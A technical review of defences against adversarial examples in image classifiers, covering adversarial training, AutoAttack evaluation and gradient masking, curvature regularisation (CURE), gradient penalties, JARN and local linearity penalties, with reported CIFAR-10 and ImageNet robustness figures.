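# Curvature regularisation, logit regularisation and noise injection as defences against adversarial examples

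## Adversarial examples, the three cheap defences, and how a defence is tested

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still recognise what it shows. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reprints the standard illustration, in which a network correctly labels a photograph as a panda but, after a faint pattern is added to the pixels, labels it a gibbon with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues reported the weakness in deep networks in 2013. Researchers have since written more than 3,000 papers on the problem, according to *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. Many of the defences in those papers failed as soon as someone attacked them properly.

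Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, trains the network on inputs that an attack has just altered to fool it. This takes a lot of computation, so researchers have proposed methods that need less, either to replace it or to supplement it. Some penalise the curvature of the loss around each input, some restrain the classifier's raw scores, and some add random noise.

### Logits, loss and the decision boundary

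An image classifier turns an input x into one raw score for each class. These scores are the logits, z_1 to z_K, and the decision function is the rule that picks the class with the largest logit. Where two logits tie for the largest, the input lies on a decision boundary, and the attacker's task is to push an input across one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for an input with true class y is

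CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class correct, p_y is about 0.67 and the loss about 0.41.

A threat model specifies what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) allows any valid image within a distance ε of the original, where ε is the perturbation budget. Distance is usually measured by the l-infinity norm, the largest change to any pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The usual budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. A white-box attacker knows the network's architecture and weights, while a black-box attacker can only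 observe its outputs. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy after a stated attack within a stated budget.

A classifier with three inputs and one score is enough to show what robustness depends on. Let the weights be (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and the input (0.6, 0.2, 0.5), and let a positive score mean class A and a negative one class B. The score is 0.30 − 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.34, so the answer is A. An attacker who may move each input by at most ε does best to move all three by the full ε, each against the sign of its weight. That lowers the score by ε × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = ε. The score therefore reaches zero at ε = 0.34, at the point (0.26, 0.54, 0.16), and no smaller l-infinity change gets there. For any linear classifier,

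smallest l-infinity change = |score| / sum of absolute weights

The score is the margin, the sum of absolute weights is the slope, and the change needed to reach the boundary depends only on their ratio. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 3.4, which looks far more confident, but it also raises the slope to 10, so the boundary stays where it was. The ratio also explains why images are so vulnerable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If each had an absolute weight of only 0.01, the slope would be 30.72, and changing each value by 0.011, less than 3/255, would be enough to cancel the same margin of 0.34.

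In a deep network, the gap between the correct logit and a rival logit replaces the score, and the gradient of that gap with respect to the input replaces the weights. The ratio of margin to slope is then only a first estimate of the distance to the boundary, because the gradient changes as the input moves. Suppose the gap along the worst direction falls as 0.34 − t − 2t² instead of 0.34 − t. The margin and slope at the starting point are unchanged, but the boundary is now at about 0.23 instead of 0.34. A defence can try to widen the margin, flatten the slope or keep the slope from changing within the budget, but a weak attack can fail even against a method that does none of these.

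### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is a min-max problem over the network's weights θ and the perturbation δ:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the adversarial example with the highest loss, and the outer minimisation trains the network on that example in the ordinary way. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice researchers approximate it with an attack that takes a fixed number of gradient steps.

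The extra computation comes from that attack. An ordinary training step takes one forward pass, which computes the outputs, and one backward pass, which computes the gradients. Each attack step adds another forward and backward pass, so an attack of K steps requires K + 1 backward passes per batch, or eleven with the common choice of ten steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that such an iteration takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Their figure is presumably below eleven because an attack step needs no gradients for the weights.

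Defences also tend to lower clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 98 CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench listed for the 8/255 budget. Their clean accuracy averages 87.49%, which is on average 7.59 points lower than that of ordinary networks with the same or a closely related architecture.

One way to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs is to weaken the attack inside it. Free adversarial training does this by reusing gradient information from one step to the next. On a small residual network for CIFAR-10, it reached 40.23% robust accuracy at 8/255, against 46.95% for ten-step training, according to *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Training on a one-step attack needs only two backward passes, but it can collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports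 a network trained this way at 8/255 that ended with 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. Both papers measured these robust accuracies with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

### What the three families change

Curvature regularisation adds a term to the training loss that penalises sharp bends in the loss near training inputs. The term can use the input Hessian, which is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, or measure how far the loss departs from its linear approximation. The term is used only in training, but one variant builds low curvature into the architecture, which is also used at inference.

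Logit regularisation penalises large logits, penalises differences between the logits of two paired images, or softens the training labels so that extreme confidence no longer lowers the training loss. It too acts only during training. The linear example is a reason for caution, since smaller scores alone do not move the decision boundary.

Noise injection adds random numbers to the input or to values inside the network during training, inference or both, depending on the method. A classifier that adds noise at inference often combines the results of several passes over the same image, which shifts some of the computation from training to inference.

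### Gradient attacks, and attacks without gradients

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss. On the linear classifier above, this is the best possible attack, and with ε = 0.34 it lands exactly on the boundary. On a neural network, the gradient is accurate only near the starting point, so one long step can fail to find an adversarial example if the loss curves along the way.

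Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. If a step takes the perturbation outside the permitted budget, a projection clips it back. Bartoldson and colleagues train with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. The steps add up to more than the budget, so the attack can change direction along the way. A network's loss has many local peaks, so evaluators also restart PGD from several random points within the budget and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

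Running an attack for more steps does not necessarily make it stronger. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, except at very small step sizes, which gave no better final result. The choice of step size strongly affected the result. An attack reported as "PGD with 100 steps" may therefore be weak.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates the gradient without a backward pass. It draws a random vector v whose entries are +1 or −1, evaluates the loss at x + cv and x − cv for some small c, divides the difference by 2c and multiplies the result by v. One draw gives a very rough estimate of the gradient, and the average of many draws approaches it. For the linear score, the estimate is (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) when v = (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1) when v = (1, −1, 1), (0.6, −0.6, −0.6) when v = (1, −1, −1), and zero when v = (1,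 1, −1). The average of these four estimates is the true gradient, (0.5, −0.3, 0.2). On an image with thousands of pixel values, SPSA needs a great many draws, and evaluators use it mainly to check attacks that rely on the network's own gradients.

Such a check is necessary because of gradient masking, the state in which gradients mislead or starve an attack although adversarial examples still exist. Wiyatno and colleagues list several ways it can come about: operations without a usable derivative, randomness in the forward pass, and gradients that vanish or explode. The vanishing kind follows directly from the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient with respect to the input is

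∇_x CE = (p_y − 1) ∇_x z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇_x z_i

When the network is almost certain, p_y is close to 1, the other probabilities are close to 0, and every term in the gradient shrinks. Multiplying the logits 2, 1 and 0 by 100 reduces the second-highest probability to around 10⁻⁴⁴, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1. The network still classifies every input as before, but a cross-entropy attack has no usable gradient. Croce and Hein observed this in a published CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues, where the gradient was zero in almost every coordinate. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD work again.

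Wiyatno and colleagues recount that early adversarial training seemed robust to white-box attacks until other researchers traced the effect to gradient masking, and that several defences at a leading 2018 conference were broken for the same reason shortly after they were accepted. Masking need not be deliberate, since any training objective that happens to flatten or scramble the gradients will appear to work when tested only with gradient attacks.

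Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. A successful attack produces an altered image that anyone can check, but when an attack fails, a better one may still succeed on the same image. The gap can be large. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one CIFAR-10 training method reaches 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer, and for most networks no useful proof exists. Croce and Hein mention an exception on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, where a model has 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack and a verified lower bound of 93.32%, which places its true robust accuracy within a range of 0.64 points.

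### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because many evaluators did a poor job of tuning attacks by hand for each new defence. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

Two of the four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its step size automatically. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point found. One version maximises cross-entropy, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer instead of the highest loss within the budget. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random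 search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image. Because it uses only the output scores, it is the one attack of the four that masked gradients cannot affect.

Croce and Hein then ran the set of attacks on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. They also tested nine entries with a random component, averaging the gradient over 20 draws at each step. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all nine, and by more than 10 points for seven of them.

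Four of their CIFAR-10 results, all at a budget of about 8/255, show why a single attack is not enough to test a defence. One is for the model of Madry and colleagues (2018), who introduced PGD adversarial training. The others are for the Atzmon model and for models by Pang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square | All four | First reported |
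|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 31.4 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

On the adversarially trained model, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other and the black-box search is weaker, as expected when the gradients are informative. On the Pang model, a cross-entropy attack barely lowers the accuracy, while two other attacks reduce it to zero. On the Xiao model, FAB fails on every image, and random search, which uses no gradients, beats every gradient attack. When a black-box attack outperforms a white-box one, the evaluator should suspect masking, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

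Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its settings are public and fixed, so a defence can resist it by chance or because its developers tuned it to. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the particular defence, is a more demanding test, but it takes expert effort each time and is hard to standardise.

### Where the records stand

RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack, accepts stronger attacks from outside, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found. As of May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 model in its published tables had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Bartoldson and colleagues trained this very large network using ten-step adversarial training with 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An ordinary network in the same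 table has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

The best ImageNet model, at 4/255, had 59.68% robust and 78.62% clean accuracy. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIR*, trained it in two stages. In the first, an attack perturbs the image, the method hides three quarters of its patches, and the network learns to reconstruct the unperturbed original, while a penalty limits how much information about the perturbed input the network's internal representation retains. In the second, the network is fine-tuned for classification. The model leads the next one by 0.12 points, or about six images if the test used 5,000, as RobustBench's example command for ImageNet does.

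Adversarial training as Madry and colleagues introduced it reaches 44.04% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Extra unlabelled images raised the figure to 59.53% in 2019, and images from diffusion models raised it to 70.69% in 2023. The current record dates from 2024, and Bunzel, writing in July 2026, found no later CIFAR-10 entry at this budget. A defence that reported 50% in 2019 was therefore competitive if the figure was sound, but would now rank near the bottom of the table. Much of the gain since then has come from data and scale, so a small network trained without extra data should still be compared with other small networks.

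Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to their training runs and predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. In a small study of theirs, people also did no better than about 90% on images produced by AutoAttack, because some of the perturbed images no longer fitted their original label, so 100% is not the right ceiling. They estimate that reaching this human level by scaling alone would take roughly 10³⁰ operations.

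Which model ranks first depends on the attack. Using AutoAttack alone, Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first, with 75.28%. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network after training. RobustBench ranks it second, at 73.10%, presumably because a stronger attack has since lowered its figure. RobustBench excludes defences that use randomness in the forward pass, on the grounds that they often make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness. Most noise-injection results therefore have no official ranking to compare with these figures.

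## CURE: penalising the curvature of the loss

The slope can steepen between an input and the decision boundary, so the margin and slope at the input do not determine how far away the boundary is. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) based a defence on this fact in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. Their method, curvature regularisation (CURE), penalises how sharply the loss bends around each image during training. They arrived at it by studying how adversarial training changes a network.

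### What adversarial training does to the loss surface

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then fine-tuned it on adversarial examples for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). They generated the examples with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. Fine-tuning let them compare the same network before and after adversarial training. They repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house-number digits, with ten epochs of fine-tuning.

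Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the change using the input Hessian H, whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to pixel values i and j. Each eigenvector of H is a direction in image space. Moving a distance t along it changes the loss by approximately the amount the gradient predicts plus λt²/2, where λ is the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue near zero means the loss is almost linear in that direction, and a large positive one means it curves sharply upward. The researchers call the sorted list of eigenvalues the curvature profile. For a CIFAR-10 image, it has 3,072 entries.

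Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) averaged the profile over 100 test images. Before adversarial fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were large and most were close to zero. Fine-tuning shrank the large ones drastically. The original network's eigenvalues are plotted on an axis from −2 to 4, and the fine-tuned network's on one from −0.04 to 0.06.

At a budget of 4/255, one-step FGSM left the original network with 38.0% accuracy and 20-step PGD left it with 0.2%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The fine-tuned network is much harder to fool, but FGSM is now nearly as effective as PGD because, on the flatter surface, the gradient at the starting point still shows which direction raises the loss across the whole budget. A large gap between one-step and many-step accuracy is therefore a rough sign of high curvature.

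This finding can be true alongside an earlier explanation that it seems to contradict. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. A linear classifier with thousands of inputs is easy to fool if its slope is large, and for a given slope, upward curvature brings the boundary even closer.

### Measuring curvature over a distance

An exact Hessian would be unsuitable for most image classifiers. They use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged, so their logits are piecewise linear functions of the input. Within each piece, the second derivatives of the logits are zero. The softmax still gives the loss some curvature, but the exact Hessian misses every change of slope where two pieces meet.

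Suppose a function has slope 1 up to t = 0.1 and slope 5 beyond it. The second derivative at t = 0 is zero, even though an attacker with a budget of 0.2 will reach the steeper part. Dividing the change in slope between t = 0 and t = 0.2 by the distance gives (5 − 1)/0.2 = 20, which reflects the increase in slope.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues do the same with gradients. For a direction z and a step length h,

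Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h

where ℓ is the loss as a function of the image. This finite difference measures how much the gradient changes over a distance comparable to an attack, and h sets that distance. It also avoids computing the full matrix, which for CIFAR-10 has more than nine million entries.

### How curvature limits the distance to the boundary

The theoretical argument treats a classifier with two classes and an image x that it classifies correctly. With the log loss, the answer stays correct as long as the loss is no higher than log 2, about 0.69, the value at which the correct class has a probability of one half. Near x, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the loss with a quadratic model:

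ℓ(x + r) ≈ ℓ(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here r is the perturbation and g the gradient at x. Let c be the gap between the loss at x and the threshold, let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, which must not be negative, and let u be its eigenvector, with length 1. Let r* be the shortest perturbation that reaches the threshold, measured by ordinary Euclidean length (the l2 norm). Theorem 1 gives a lower and an upper bound on its length:

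(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

A perturbation of length α can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖α through the gradient and by at most να²/2 through the curvature. To succeed, it must raise the loss by c, so solving ‖g‖α + να²/2 = c for α gives the lower bound. For the upper bound, an attacker can move along u or −u, whichever raises the loss. The loss has then risen by c at the distance on the right-hand side, so the shortest successful perturbation is no longer than that.

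The table shows both bounds for a gradient of length 1 and a loss gap of 1. For the upper bound, the component of the gradient along u is 0.5. (A gap of 1 is convenient for illustration, but with the log loss and two classes it cannot exceed 0.69.)

| Curvature ν | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

At zero curvature, the lower bound is c/‖g‖, the same ratio of margin to slope as for a linear classifier. At high curvature, both bounds approach √(2c/ν), so the gradient hardly matters and an attacker can succeed with a small perturbation even if the loss is nearly flat at x. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2νc²/‖g‖³, but it is useful only at low curvature. With the values in the table, it turns negative once ν exceeds 0.5.

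The bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the average alignment between the gradient and u, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.43 to 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning. The alignment between two random directions in a space of this size is typically about 0.02.

The theorem explains why curvature should matter, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network is robust. It compares networks that differ in curvature but have the same gradient and loss gap at x, and training holds neither fixed. A method that lowers curvature may also shrink the loss gap, which would offset some of the benefit, and smaller logits lower the measured curvature without moving the boundary. The quadratic model must also remain accurate all the way to the boundary, which is an assumption for a piecewise linear network. Finally, the theorem bounds the Euclidean length of a perturbation, while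 the experiments use the l-infinity norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that the first bound implies one on the second norm, but the conversion is loose. For example, a perturbation that changes each of 3,072 pixel values by the same amount has a Euclidean length about 55 times its largest single change.

### From the Hessian to a training penalty

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether low curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust or merely accompanies some other cause. They trained networks directly for low curvature and checked whether the networks became robust.

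They start by penalising the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Squaring makes large eigenvalues count most. It also penalises negative ones, although downward bending slows the rise of the loss and works in the defender's favour. Computing 3,072 eigenvalues for every training image would be far too slow, but the same sum equals an average that needs no eigenvalues:

Σᵢ λᵢ² = E‖Hz‖²

where z is a random vector with independent standard normal entries. If H has eigenvalues 3 and 1, for instance, then ‖Hz‖² is 9z₁² + z₂² in the coordinates of its eigenvectors. Each squared entry averages 1, so the expression averages 10, which is 3² + 1².

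Replacing Hz with the finite difference turns the penalty into the average of ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖² / h². Estimating it well would still take many random directions, each with its own backward pass, and most of them would be wasted because only a few eigenvalues are large. So Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use a single direction that they expect to be highly curved. Earlier studies had found high curvature along the gradient, and the alignment scores point the same way. Since the attacks they want to resist have an l-infinity budget, they take the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1:

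z = sign(∇ℓ(x)) / ‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖

L_r = ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Training then minimises ℓ + γL_r, where γ sets the strength of the penalty and absorbs the factor 1/h². Using the gradient instead of its sign gave almost identical results.

With one fixed direction per image, the penalty no longer estimates the sum of squared eigenvalues, so training could in principle flatten the loss along z and leave it curved elsewhere. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked this during fine-tuning by estimating the full sum from 100 random directions for each of 1,000 images. The sum fell along with the penalty, and accuracy under PGD rose.

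Training on FGSM examples often fails because a network can bend the loss surface so that the loss dips at the FGSM example and rises nearby, which leaves it open to attacks with more steps. CURE also uses a point in the FGSM direction from x, x + hz, but it penalises the difference between the gradients at x and x + hz. A bend that changes the slope between these points therefore raises the penalty.

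Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs, a ResNet-18 with γ = 4 and a much wider 28-layer WideResNet with γ = 8. They raised h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five epochs and then held it there. This h probably refers to pixel values between 0 and 1, although they state that pixel values run from 0 to 255. On the 0-to-1 scale, a step of length 1.5 changes each value by 6.9/255, just inside the budget of 8/255. On the 0-to-255 scale, it would change each value by only 0.03, which is too small for the finite difference to serve its purpose of measuring curvature at the scale of an attack.

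Computing the penalty takes two backward passes, compared with around ten for a strong attack in adversarial training. The overall saving is harder to determine, because updating the weights requires differentiating through the two gradients, which takes more computation than an ordinary backward pass. The 20 epochs are also in addition to the original training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count passes and epochs but don't report running times.

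### Accuracy under attack

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. The adversarial training figures in their comparison are for Madry and colleagues' method. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD-20 | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
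| WideResNet, PGD-20 | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |
| WideResNet, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |

The abstract's description of CURE as on par with adversarial training is generous, since CURE trailed by 7.4 points on the smaller network and 4.4 on the larger. The body of the paper calls the results slightly worse. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the gap may arise because adversarial training also controls higher-order effects that a quadratic model leaves out, or because their settings for γ and h were not the best. CURE also trailed on SVHN, where a ResNet-18 kept 28.4% accuracy under ten-step PGD at a budget of 12/255, against a published 33% for adversarial training.

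Still, CURE raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 36.3% without training on the loss at attacked images. This is good evidence that low curvature contributes to robustness, but weaker evidence that it explains all of adversarial training's effect, because CURE did not fully match adversarial training and did not hold the gradient or the loss gap fixed.

A flatter loss should make gradient attacks more reliable, so CURE should be less likely than most defences to cause gradient masking. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for masking on the WideResNet. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 40 and then to 100 lowered accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. Accuracy under SPSA, a gradient-free attack, was 44.5%, so SPSA was weaker than PGD, as expected without masking. They also compared the margin between the correct logit and the rival logit after each attack on 1,000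 images, and SPSA found a clearly stronger perturbation than PGD for only a few.

### What stronger attacks left

Croce and Hein included both CURE networks in their AutoAttack evaluation. The WideResNet's robust accuracy fell from the reported 41.4% to 38.50%, and the ResNet-18's fell from 36.3% to 33.70%. These drops of 2.9 and 2.6 points are similar to the 3.0-point drop for Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained model. Several defences with much better published figures dropped far more. One by Zhang and Xu fell from a reported 68.7% to 36.45%, below CURE's WideResNet.

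On the WideResNet, Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss left CURE with 41.72% accuracy, almost exactly the original figure. The version that targets each wrong class with a scale-free loss left 38.50%, and no other attack succeeded on any further images. Random search, which doesn't use gradients, was again weaker, leaving 47.69%. The original evaluation therefore overstated robustness modestly because its attack was too narrow, not because gradients were masked.

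*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019), whose team included Fawzi, one of CURE's designers, tested CURE on a published model and on one the team trained themselves. For their own model, they used a different learning-rate schedule and softplus, log(1 + eˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. They did the same for adversarial training. Their weaker attack takes 20 gradient-sign steps, and the stronger one runs 200 steps towards every wrong class from 20 random starting points.

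| CIFAR-10 model, 8/255 | Clean | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, published | 87.25 | 48.89 | 44.54 |
| CURE, published | 80.76 | 39.76 | 37.57 |
| Adversarial training, retrained with softplus | 85.11 | 56.76 | 48.79 |
| CURE, retrained with softplus | 84.31 | 48.56 | 45.43 |

Retraining added 7.9 points to CURE's robust accuracy and 3.5 to its clean accuracy, and cut its deficit to adversarial training from 7.0 points to 3.4. The original settings had evidently limited the method, as its designers suspected. Qin and colleagues attribute the improvement of their retrained models largely to the learning-rate schedule. The smooth activation could also have helped, since CURE assumes a loss that bends gradually. Two of Qin and colleagues' comparisons, both on a deeper network, isolate the activation's effect. Softplus, the smooth activation, outperformed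 ReLU with adversarial training (49.79% against 46.89%) but not with TRADES (50.53% against 50.84%), a variant that penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

The retrained CURE model lost 3.1 points between the weaker and the stronger attack, while the adversarially trained one lost 8.0. This is further evidence against masking in CURE, and it means that a weak attack makes CURE look worse relative to adversarial training than it is. Qin and colleagues then developed their own penalty, LLR, which searches for the point where the loss departs most from a straight line. LLR outperformed both methods.

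### Penalising the gradient alone

There is an older and simpler way to smooth the loss, which is to penalise its slope. Drucker and LeCun introduced this in 1992 as double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on ordinary unseen data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to adversarial examples. Their networks minimise

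CE(x, y) + λ‖∇_x CE(x, y)‖²

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The method roughly doubled the training time per batch. Single-step adversarial training, which they used for comparison, roughly tripled it.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested small convolutional networks on MNIST, SVHN and a set of letter images. Their networks were robust to FGSM examples made for other models, and at large budgets they were more robust to these than networks trained on FGSM examples. The networks were much less robust to FGSM examples made for them specifically, and Ross and Doshi-Velez describe them as apparently vulnerable to white-box attacks.

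Ross and Doshi-Velez argued that accuracy was misleading for two iterative attacks, because the altered digits often came to resemble the attacker's target class. They asked 11 people to label such images. On MNIST, people chose the target class for 16.4% of the images made against gradient-penalised networks, compared with 2.0% for undefended ones. Having to redraw the digit puts an attacker at a disadvantage, but this test did not hold the changes to a small per-pixel limit, so the result does not carry over to threat models that do, such as 8/255.

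Chan, Tay and colleagues (2019), in *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, tested double backpropagation on CIFAR-10 at that budget. The trained model's accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM, 0.05% under five-step PGD and 0% under ten-step PGD.

Theorem 1 suggests why. With a loss gap of 1 and a curvature of 100, cutting the gradient from 1 to 0.1 raises the lower bound only from 0.13 to 0.14, because the loss starts out flatter but soon becomes steep. Cutting the curvature to 10 instead, with the gradient still at 1, raises the bound to 0.36. At zero curvature, the same cut in the gradient would increase the distance tenfold. A gradient penalty therefore helps most when the network's loss is already close to linear, which the penalty itself does not ensure.

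Chan and colleagues proposed constraining the appearance of the input gradient instead of its size. Adversarially trained networks tend to have input gradients that resemble the image, while those of ordinary networks look like noise. Their method, JARN, passes the gradient through a small adaptor layer to a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell adapted gradients from real images. The classifier learns both to label images correctly and to produce gradients that fool the discriminator. An epoch of JARN took 217 seconds, compared with 704 for seven-step adversarial training.

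JARN kept 93.9% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy fell from 67.2% under FGSM to 50.0% after five steps of PGD, 27.6% after ten and 15.5% after 20. Part of that 15.5% may come from the random noise that JARN adds to its training images, since a network trained with such noise alone kept 7.48%. Chan and colleagues ruled out masking because adversarial examples transferred from another model did less damage than a direct attack, but this shows only that the direct attack was the stronger of the two. Accuracy was still falling at 20 steps, so the defence needed testing with more. When Croce and Hein ran 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, accuracy fell to 2.06%, and all four attacks together reduced it to 0.26%.

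Chan and colleagues also combined JARN with single-step adversarial training and reported 46.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 45.9% of seven-step adversarial training. The combination took less than half as long per epoch. Croce and Hein's result is for JARN alone, so it does not show how the combination would perform.

The poor record of gradient penalties may be partly due to the networks researchers tested them on. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, found that the penalties' success depends critically on smooth activation functions. On ImageNet, a vision transformer with smooth activations and a gradient penalty reached 52% robust accuracy, against 56% for a leading form of three-step adversarial training, while using 60% of the computation. This fits the account from Theorem 1. In a ReLU network,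 the slope can jump just beyond the training image, where a penalty on the gradient at the image does not directly constrain it. With a smooth activation, the slope changes gradually, so keeping it small at the image is more likely to keep it small nearby. CURE addresses the same problem by computing a second gradient some distance from the image.

Researchers have since applied curvature penalties to the related problem of stabilising attributions, which are scores for how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) shows that the largest absolute eigenvalue of the input Hessian bounds the curvature, so shrinking that eigenvalue makes attributions less sensitive to very small changes in the input. The study compares an explicit curvature penalty with an implicit method based on the choice of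 learning rates. Both were among the methods that gave the most localised attention patterns, but the explicit penalty took substantially more computation. CURE takes less computation than multi-step adversarial training, but it has no such advantage over adjusting the learning rates of a network that needs training anyway.

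## Local linearity penalties: LLR, GradAlign and ELLE

CURE measures curvature in one direction, fixed in advance by the gradient at the image. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues instead searches the whole perturbation budget. They motivate it with an experiment on how many attack steps adversarial training needs.

### Adversarial training with too few steps

Qin and colleagues trained a 28-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 five times, with a different number of PGD steps in the training attack each time. Throughout each run they tracked the local linearity measure:

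γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|

The linear approximation to the loss at the perturbed image x + δ is ℓ(x) + δᵀ∇ℓ(x), and γ is the largest error of this approximation for any δ within the budget. Robust accuracy in the table is measured under the strongest attack tested.

| PGD steps in training | γ | Clean (%) | Robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | around 10 | 84.42 | 0.0 |
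| 2 | around 10 | 83.67 | 0.0 |
| 4 | around 0.1 | 87.70 | 45.91 |
| 8 | around 0.1 | 87.20 | 46.03 |
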